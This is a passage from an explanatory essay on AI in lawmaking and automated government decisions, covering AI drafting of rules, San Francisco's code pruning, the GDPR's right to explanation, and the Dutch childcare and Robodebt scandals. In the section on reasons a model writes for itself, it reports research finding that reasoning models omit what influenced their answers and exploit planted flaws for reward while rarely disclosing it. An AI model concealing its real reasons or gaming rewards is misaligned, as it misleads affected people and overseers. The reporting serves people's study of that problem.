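The model also leaves out most of politics. Legislators negotiate, hold hearings and vote, and AI may not reduce the cost of that work much. If drafting accounts for half the cost of a rule, eliminating the drafting cost would only lower the total cost per rule to 0.5 and raise the total to 200. The rule-maker in the model never repeals anything, and the "benefit" of a rule is whatever the rule-maker gains from it, which could be a lobbyist's support. The model also counts all rules equally, although Ines needs the childcare rules far more than those on shipping.

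Finally, the model doesn't define what it means to "follow" a rule with AI. A week after using BallotBot, when they no longer had the chatbot open, its users had lost their advantage over readers of the official guide. So r could be large while Ines is using a chatbot but close to 1 when she signs a contract with a new nursery without asking it.

### Governments that draft with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Complex federal rules can take months or years to write. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for official review in 30 days, and said that producing the draft with Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he wanted rules that were "good enough" and added, "We're flooding the zone." Much like the rule-maker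 in the model, he planned to produce more rules because each would take less work to write.

The early results were less impressive than the plan. At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to find mistakes.

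The need to check AI's work may limit how much effort it saves agencies in writing rules. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly review. A government lawyer can easily check whether a model has read one court decision correctly. Checking its claim that a rule fits all the relevant decisions could take her as long as doing the research herself, and Ascher thinks agencies shouldn't use AI for such tasks. An agency in a hurry may ignore this advice, but it risks having a court strike down the rule if it fails to answer important public comments.

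The same administration wanted AI to help remove rules. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency, then the administration's cost-cutting body, to scan about 200,000 federal rules and mark half for elimination. In a pilot at the housing department, the AI misread some rules and wrongly flagged them as going beyond what the statute allowed. Deleting rules on that basis would make the law shorter without necessarily making it easier to follow. A landlord or tenant who used to look up the answer in a rule might have to guess what a broad statute requires.

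The United Arab Emirates has the most far-reaching plans. In April 2025 it announced that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones under a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* reports that the government hoped to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

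A government white paper from January 2026 is more cautious. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, it puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", and the planned system would look for gaps, conflicts and redundant provisions across all the country's laws. Users could ask it which laws apply to their situation. But a lawyer at the firm expects the rules for businesses to change more often. The cost model only counts rules, so it leaves out the effort of relearning a law that stays the same length but changes every few months.

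### Pruning San Francisco's code

San Francisco's municipal code and the resolutions of its legislature, the Board of Supervisors, contain nearly 16 million words, according to the City Attorney's Office. Many provisions no longer serve a purpose. One required a report every other year on zones for newspaper racks, although the city no longer has any.

Researchers at RegLab, a Stanford University group that works with governments, built a search tool called STARA to find such provisions. STARA first adds the information that a lawyer would use to interpret each provision, such as its place in the code, the other provisions it refers to and the code's definitions of its terms. A language model then checks the provisions against a description, such as "requires a department to write a report". A keyword search would miss any duty worded unexpectedly. In a trial, STARA found all 113 city commissions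 on the city attorney's list and more than 30 that were missing from it.

Stanford RegLab (2025), which made the tool, claims from its own measurements that the tool makes leading language models up to three times more accurate at complex statutory searches than a general-purpose system. According to an article by NVIDIA, which sells the chips such models run on, one search takes 20 minutes and costs about 86 cents, compared with 8 to 13.5 hours and $3,000 for two people.

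STARA found 528 duties to write reports. The supervisors couldn't amend about 40 of them, mostly because they were in the city charter or came from ballot initiatives. City lawyers reviewed the other 488 with the departments responsible. Some departments discovered duties this way, so the search improved collective understanding of the code before anyone deleted anything.

The city then put its changes into a single 362-page ordinance, which was harder to follow. According to Mission Local (2026), the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, complained that the official summary left out some of the changes and that she and a colleague had trouble working out exactly what other changes did. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told the board that she had run the text through the chatbot Claude to understand it. The board postponed its vote by two weeks.

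In that time the sponsors restored several reports, including one that gives the city's women's department data on domestic violence. The ordinance then passed seven to four, Mission Local reported in July 2026. It still reduced the audit of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The San Francisco Public Press counts about 140 reports eliminated. Ho and colleagues, who helped build STARA, say the city deleted or consolidated 174, but that figure matches the original June 2025 proposal, so the final number is probably slightly lower.

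These reports are also one of the ways residents learn what their government does, so cutting them simplifies the rules but removes a source of public understanding. Supporters of the ordinance had good evidence that few people read them. The planning department wasn't producing about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40 per cent, and apparently nobody noticed. But low readership becomes a weaker reason to cut reports as AI gets better at reading them. If the city keeps writing them, software of the kind Forethought proposes could go through every report each year, making even those that no person reads useful again, and it might have caught the eviction error.

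AI also did little to change the incentives that had made the code so long. As Ho and colleagues explain, voters reward legislators for passing new laws but rarely for maintaining old ones. San Francisco's reporting duties more than doubled between 2000 and 2025. A 2023 ordinance meant to reduce them removed two and added one. With STARA, the city went from the idea to a proposed ordinance in about two months, but then took more than a year to pass it.

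Ho and colleagues want Congress to set up "Sludge Units", expert commissions that would find obsolete provisions and submit them for repeal in one package, which Congress would have to accept or reject without amendment. Congress has closed military bases this way, because few members will vote to close a single base that a colleague wants to keep. The procedure might well solve the incentive problem, but it would make Calvillo's problem worse. If San Francisco's supervisors had been unable to amend their ordinance, they could have saved the report on domestic violence only by rejecting the whole ordinance. The commissions would be limited to obsolete provisions, but people will disagree about what counts as obsolete, though an annual surveillance audit plainly still does something.

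The project also started with reporting duties, which are the easiest rules to remove because they apply to city departments rather than residents, and deleting one rarely affects the rest of the code. Permit rules are more tightly connected, so removing one may mean rewriting dozens of others. Benefit rules would probably be harder still, because each condition saves money or satisfies somebody who fought for it. Where legislators' incentives stay the same, AI therefore seems most likely to clear out a lot of obsolete text while the rules that govern people's lives keep growing.

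### Explaining bills without shortening them

Governments can also use AI to explain their rules. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether a language model could write first drafts of explanatory notes, the plain summaries that accompany a bill. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, the trial covered only bills that amend an existing law. These are especially hard to read, because readers can't understand an instruction like "in section 12, replace 'month' with 'week'" without looking up section 12.

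The prototype first used ordinary software to split up the bill and match each change to the law it would alter. The model then summarized what the change would do, and a drafter could edit the summary or ask for another. Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, the contractor's own account, reports that giving the model a whole bill worked poorly, while giving it one clause at a time worked much better. The team tried models of different sizes and trained a small one on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation. Larger models generally wrote better summaries, but their mistakes were harder to spot, and the team worried that drafters would trust them too much.

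Nobody measured whether the tool saved time, let alone whether readers understood bills better. Working clause by clause can also hide how clauses interact. If one clause shortens the deadline for reporting a new nursery and another suspends payments after a late report, accurate summaries of each could still leave a parent unaware of their combined effect. A drafter would have to notice the connection and add it.

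Sanders has worked on a similar project for people outside government. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, published on Schneier on Security, he describes a Massachusetts platform that uses AI to explain what bills do and how they move through the legislature. Legislators there file about 8,000 bills a year. Campaigners who could never read them all might find the few that affect them, even if the bills themselves are no simpler.

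### Simplexity

Explanations can make the law look simpler than it is. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) use the title word for what happens when a government explains complicated law in clear, simple terms without changing the law or drawing attention to what the explanation leaves out. They studied the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, whose publications often present unclear law as if it were clear. In *Smart Takes*, an article for general readers, Osofsky (2016) imagines someone rushing to finish a tax return on 15 April, the day it is due, who wants to know what to put on the form rather than which courts disagree about it.

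Such guidance can both help and mislead the same person. Suppose the law lets workers deduct the cost of a course that improves their skills in their current job, but not the cost of one that qualifies them for a new occupation. Suppose also that courts disagree about courses that do both. On its website, the tax office says only, "You can deduct a course that improves your skills in your current job."

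Ines, who works in an office, takes a $200 spreadsheet course and follows the tax office's guidance to deduct it. The guidance is right, and it saves her from paying an adviser. The next year she spends $2,000 on a bookkeeping certificate, which helps her at work but would also let her set up as a bookkeeper. The tax office's online tool asks whether the course improves her skills in her current job. She answers yes, and it tells her to deduct the full cost, which saves her $500 at a tax rate of 25 per cent. If the tax office later disallows the deduction because the certificate would let her start a new occupation, and its guidance doesn't bind it, she will owe the $500 plus interest.

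Mistakes in guidance can also favour the government. If Ines had read on the website that nobody can deduct a course leading to a qualification, she would have claimed nothing, even though a court might have allowed the deduction. She would probably never find out, because tax inspectors look for deductions that people shouldn't have taken. Blank and Osofsky note that simplexity sometimes benefits the government and sometimes taxpayers. They expected it to spread to interactive tax filing and government-prepared returns.

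Automated guidance can mislead people more easily than a leaflet can. A leaflet is written for everyone, so a careful reader may wonder whether her case is different. A tool that has just asked about her circumstances seems to have taken any differences into account. Blank and Osofsky discuss such tools in *Legal Calculators and the Tax System*. Michelle Layser's review, reposted by Media Dragon (2019), summarises their view that oversimplified guidance leads to errors.

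AI could reduce this problem. Cauble (2019) notes that the IRS can shorten its publications by leaving out details, caveats and exceptions. A chatbot doesn't have to fit everything onto a page, so it can mention an exception only when it matters. It could ask Ines whether the certificate would qualify her for a new occupation, tell her that the courts disagree, and explain what she would owe if she lost. But the tax office would have to want this, even though taxpayers who are told the law is uncertain make more phone calls and raise more disputes than those who get a confident answer and file their returns.

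Good explanations could also weaken the pressure to simplify the law itself. In an article on Procedurally Taxing, a tax procedure blog, Blank and Osofsky count billions of hours of paperwork and stress each year among the burdens of tax complexity. Those hours give voters a reason to complain, and their complaints help deter legislators from passing complicated rules. If AI filled in the forms for everyone, legislators could add new conditions with less fear of a backlash. In the cost model, better reading tools would then lower the cost of rules to the people who write them, so r and k would rise together.

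## Can automated decisions be explained to the people they affect?

Ines needs an explanation of the specific decision to stop her childcare payment. Even an accurate guide to the rules, with every exception in it, would not tell her why the payment stopped. Whether anyone can explain the decision to her depends on what makes it opaque.

### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, separated three sources of opacity that people often run together.

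- **Secrecy:** The agency or its supplier knows how the score works and won't say. A legislature or a court can order them to disclose it, either to the public or, if publication would help fraudsters, to an inspector.
- **Lack of training:** The agency publishes the formula, but Ines can't read it because she never studied statistics. She needs someone to translate it, such as an adviser, a journalist or a chatbot.
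- **The model itself:** The agency publishes everything, and the best statisticians in the country still can't fully say why the model scored her as it did. The agency then has to use a simpler model, or wait for researchers to learn more about the one it has.

A remedy for one of these problems does little for the other two. Publishing ten million numbers from inside a model meets a demand for openness but doesn't help Ines understand the decision. A statistics course won't help her with a formula that a supplier keeps secret. An agency can also misrepresent which problem it has, for instance by calling a short formula too complicated to explain when it doesn't want to publish it.

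### A score simple enough to work out by hand

Suppose the agency's score uses only three facts about a family, each of which counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't:

z = −2 + 0.8 × (late form) + 1.5 × (income change) + 0.6 × (second child)

The software then turns z into an estimated probability that the claim contains an error:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula converts any value of z into a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when z is 0. The agency flags every file that scores 0.5 or above and stops the payments.

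In this simplified version of her story, Ines sent in a form late, her income changed during the year, and she has a second child. Her z is 0.9 and her probability is 0.71. The table shows what would have happened if her file had been different.

| Facts in the file | z | Probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 | 0.71 | Yes |
| All except the late form | 0.1 | 0.52 | Yes |
| All except the second child | 0.3 | 0.57 | Yes |
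| All except the income change | −0.6 | 0.35 | No |
| Income change only | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

The agency could explain this decision in several ways. One is an *attribution*, which divides the score among the facts that produced it. The three facts added 2.9 points to Ines's z, including 1.5 from the income change and 0.8 from the late form. She would learn that the income change counted most, but she might wrongly conclude that sending the form on time would have saved her payment.

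A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for her to get another result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different result. Removing Ines's income change lowers her score to 0.35, below the cut-off, while removing either of the other facts leaves it above. The agency could therefore write, "We would not have stopped your payment if your income had stayed the same." This explanation is short and faithful, and it needs no mathematics.

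It is also true only of files like hers. A parent with one child, a late form and an income change has a probability of 0.57. Filing on time would have lowered it to 0.38 and changed the outcome. If Ines told her neighbour that late forms don't matter, the neighbour could lose money by believing her.

A third kind of explanation describes the whole system. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in only eight ways, and checking all eight shows that the agency flags families whose income changed and who also have a late form or a second child, and nobody else. With this rule, Ines could predict the agency's decision on any file and say what would change it, which is what understanding the score means. The formula contains the same information, but most parents would never work out the rule from it.

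### What the counterfactual leaves out

None of these explanations shows Ines whether the agency was allowed to do this. The statute might forbid the agency from stopping payments before someone has checked the file, or treating a second child as a sign of error might be unlawful discrimination. To find out, she needs a *justification*, an account of why the agency is entitled to decide this way, which even a perfect account of the arithmetic wouldn't give her.

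The counterfactual also doesn't show whether the score is accurate. A probability of 0.71 should mean that about 71 of every 100 families like hers have an error in their claim. If the agency checked and found errors in only 20, the explanation would still describe the formula correctly, even though the score was far too high. The facts in the file may also be wrong. If an employer reported a single bonus as a permanent pay rise, for example, Ines should dispute the record rather than the formula.

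The explanation also doesn't give Ines much to act on. She can't undo a change in her income, and the rules require her to report it. A parent who read the explanation as advice might turn down extra hours or hide them. It mainly helps Ines with her appeal, because she now knows to send her payslips instead of an apology for the late form.

### When the model is larger

With thirty yes-or-no facts instead of three, there are more than a billion possible files, too many for anyone to read a general rule off a table. Someone with access to the model can still change one fact in Ines's file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. They don't need to know how the model works inside, so counterfactuals remain available in some form even for models that nobody can fully explain.

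Some tools automate the process by changing a file slightly many times, recording how the score responds, and fitting a simple formula that roughly matches the model for similar files. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, counts such methods, along with process logs and duties to disclose, among the partial remedies that make transparency an "easy" problem. He means that people can at least picture a solution, though he grants that implementing one is costly and contested.

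A simple formula fitted around a complex model is only an approximation, and it can be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded that agencies and courts should instead use models that people can read. She disputed the common belief that they would have to give up accuracy. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as the bail program COMPAS.

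Her argument is persuasive for a benefits agency, whose files consist mostly of dates, amounts and checkboxes. It is less persuasive where the useful information is in letters, medical reports or photographs, because no one can write a short list of rules for interpreting those. An agency that wanted software to interpret them would probably use a large language model.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

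A language model could read Ines's file, recommend a suspension and write her a polite paragraph of reasons. The paragraph would probably be clearer than anything the agency sends out now. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reasons it gives are what produced the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. These models write out their steps before answering. Each model received the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning should have mentioned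 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted flaw that let the models earn a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

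Both models are old by now, and exam questions differ from benefit files. Leaving out an influence is a milder failing than inventing a reason, but it would still hurt Ines. If her postcode influenced the model's decision but its explanation mentioned only her hours, she would send in timesheets and lose. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

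People also write reasons after they have decided. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites an ethnographic study of a Chinese court where judges first decided who should win and then asked a language model to justify the decision. The reasons given to the parties had played no part in the outcome. Judges justified decisions after the fact long before language models existed, but a judge who has to write the opinion herself sometimes finds that she can't justify her decision, and changes her mind. She loses that check if she uses a model that can argue for any result.

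Nielsen and colleagues partly blame the chat window, which shows one answer from one model even though the same question might produce a different answer on the next attempt. They recommend tools that record many outputs and display them side by side. A caseworker who asked twenty times for the reasons behind Ines's suspension, and got five different explanations, would know not to put any of them in a letter. Twenty identical explanations would be less informative, because a model can repeat the same omission every time.

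### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by examining a model's internal computations instead of its account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the answer's rough size, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used.

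Results like this show that researchers can sometimes catch an unfaithful explanation by direct inspection. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take an expert hours. Ines's file is longer than an arithmetic problem, and an agency may suspend thousands of families in a month.

The field's aims have since become more modest. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using whatever partial methods helped with practical safety problems. Horvitz and West also thought partial insight was worth having. An auditor might well use a partial method to find that a model uses nationality. But as of 2026, no agency could rely on interpretability research to produce a complete and faithful explanation for each person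 a large model affects.

### What European law requires

People in the European Union can demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Article 15 lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where the law authorises it. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it is based on legal authorisation, which is most likely for a benefits agency, the authorising law must contain its own safeguards.

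For years it was unclear how much information that meant. The answer came from a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, whom the courts call CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and cited trade secrets as its reason for saying no more.

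Its account was also hard to reconcile with what had happened, so although CK could read it, she had no reason to believe it. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received showed that she had very good credit, while the profile actually used had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the law. The city authority that had to enforce the ruling then decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new. She went back to court, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. He said she should receive the data used, the formula, the value the company gave to each fact about her, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted her to see a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the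 company was telling the truth.

The Vienna judges asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the judges found that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, and they set out what it must contain:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.
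- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the processing doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court may accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

The last point is a counterfactual explanation, so the sentence about Ines's income might satisfy the law. The phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring that explanations be faithful. If the operator used a different profile from the one CK saw, the company had to explain the difference.

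The Court of Justice did not give CK everything the expert had wanted. A company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must hand the material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This is a sensible way to handle secrecy because a judge can compare the explanation with the real formula, though CK has to take the judge's word for it.

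The ruling deals well with the first two sources of opacity, since companies can no longer refuse outright to explain a decision or just give people a complex formula. It is harder to apply to a model that nobody can fully explain. An agency could run such a model on altered versions of Ines's file and report what changed the result, and a court might accept that. If the agency couldn't do even that, the ruling suggests that using the model would be illegal, because complexity is no defence. That gives agencies a good reason to follow Rudin's advice.

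Getting an explanation can also take years. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. Even then the case was not over, because the Court interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far, and a parent with a nursery bill due on Friday can't wait that long.

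An organisation might also try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve each decision, so that it no longer rests "solely" on automated processing. The Court had partly limited this tactic in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. If a caseworker spends a minute on each suspension, whether Article 22 still covers Ines's case would probably depend on how often the caseworker disagrees with the score.

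### Article 86 and the delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 fills some of that gap. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. It requires the organisation that used the system, not the one that built it, to give an affected person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists judging who may receive public benefits as a high-risk use, so a score like Ines's should qualify. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

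It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amending law also kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so, judging by the text, the right to an explanation already applies.

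The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't apply to any system before then. Ines could answer that the Act already lists the high-risk uses, and that legislators could easily have said so if they wanted to delay Article 86. Both readings are arguable, and a court may have to choose between them.

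The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that started using its score in November 2027 and didn't significantly change its design might therefore owe Ines no explanation under Article 86 for almost three years. It would still have to answer her under the GDPR, which the delay doesn't affect.

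### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In a much worse case than Ines's, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade. It ordered many of them to repay years of childcare allowance, which for some came to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 under the title *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

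The tax authority used a model that learned from past files to select applications for checking. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International (2021) added in *Xenophobic Machines* that the officials who reviewed the flagged files were given no information about why the model had scored them highly. Technical opacity and secrecy therefore kept parents from knowing that their nationality had counted against them, and even the official handling their file could not have told them.

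But the score only determined whom the authority checked. The authority ruined families by what it did next, and much of that needed no algorithm. In 2014, for example, it stopped the allowances of a large group of parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing what any one of them had done. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in a 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, and found it disproportionately harsh.

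The authority also applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and she could prove that she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share, leaving €500 unaccounted for. A proportionate rule would have reduced her allowance by about €417, but under the authority's reading of the law she could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

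Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no usable answer. Officials asked for more documents without saying which were missing, and some parents who later requested their files received them with many pages blacked out. The parliamentary committee held ministers, officials, legislators and judges partly responsible, and sharply criticised the poor information the authority gave to parents, courts and parliament. A better explanation of the risk score would have exposed the discrimination sooner, but it would not have told parents which receipts were missing, as any official with the file could have done.

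People uncovered the scandal by comparing cases. A lawyer for many of the Eindhoven parents saw that they had all been treated the same way. The Ombudsman investigated, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained documents, and two members of parliament kept asking questions that ministers answered badly. An internal legal adviser had already written in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020.

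### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a programme, later called Robodebt, to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only a total for the year. The software used no machine learning. If a recipient didn't supply better evidence, it divided the annual total by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

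In a hypothetical case, a woman is out of work for half the year and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over all 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she earned nothing. She then receives a demand to repay benefits to which she was fully entitled.

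This calculation was simple, and one sentence about averaging would have let many recipients spot the mistake, but the government's early letters didn't explain it clearly. They asked people to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from several years before, and those who no longer had their payslips could end up with a debt based on the average. In effect, recipients had to disprove debts that the government had not established. More than 400,000 people received such debts.

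The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the government's own lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. An outside law firm gave similar advice in a 2018 draft, which the department never asked it to finalise. The officials responsible either knew about the legal problem or could have found out by reading their own files, so their failure was not caused by a system too opaque for them to understand.

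Recipients could appeal, and from 2017 some of them won. Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge his decisions at the next level, where the rulings would have been public, and kept sending letters to everyone else. Each successful appellant was able to fully contest the decision, but other recipients learned nothing from these rulings because first-level rulings stayed private.

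A court case ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, sued in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Later that year the Solicitor-General advised the government that it could not lawfully base debts on averaging alone. In November the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no valid basis. The government stopped relying solely on averages that month and agreed in 2020 to repay about A$721 million.

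If Ines's agency ever refuses to explain itself, these cases suggest she should find other parents who received the same letter, because the lawyer in Eindhoven noticed a pattern, and private rulings in Australia kept one hidden. Ines should also ask for the legal basis of the suspension, in addition to the reason for her score. A full account of the arithmetic in the first Robodebt letter would have helped many people protect themselves, but the officials already understood the arithmetic when they sent it.
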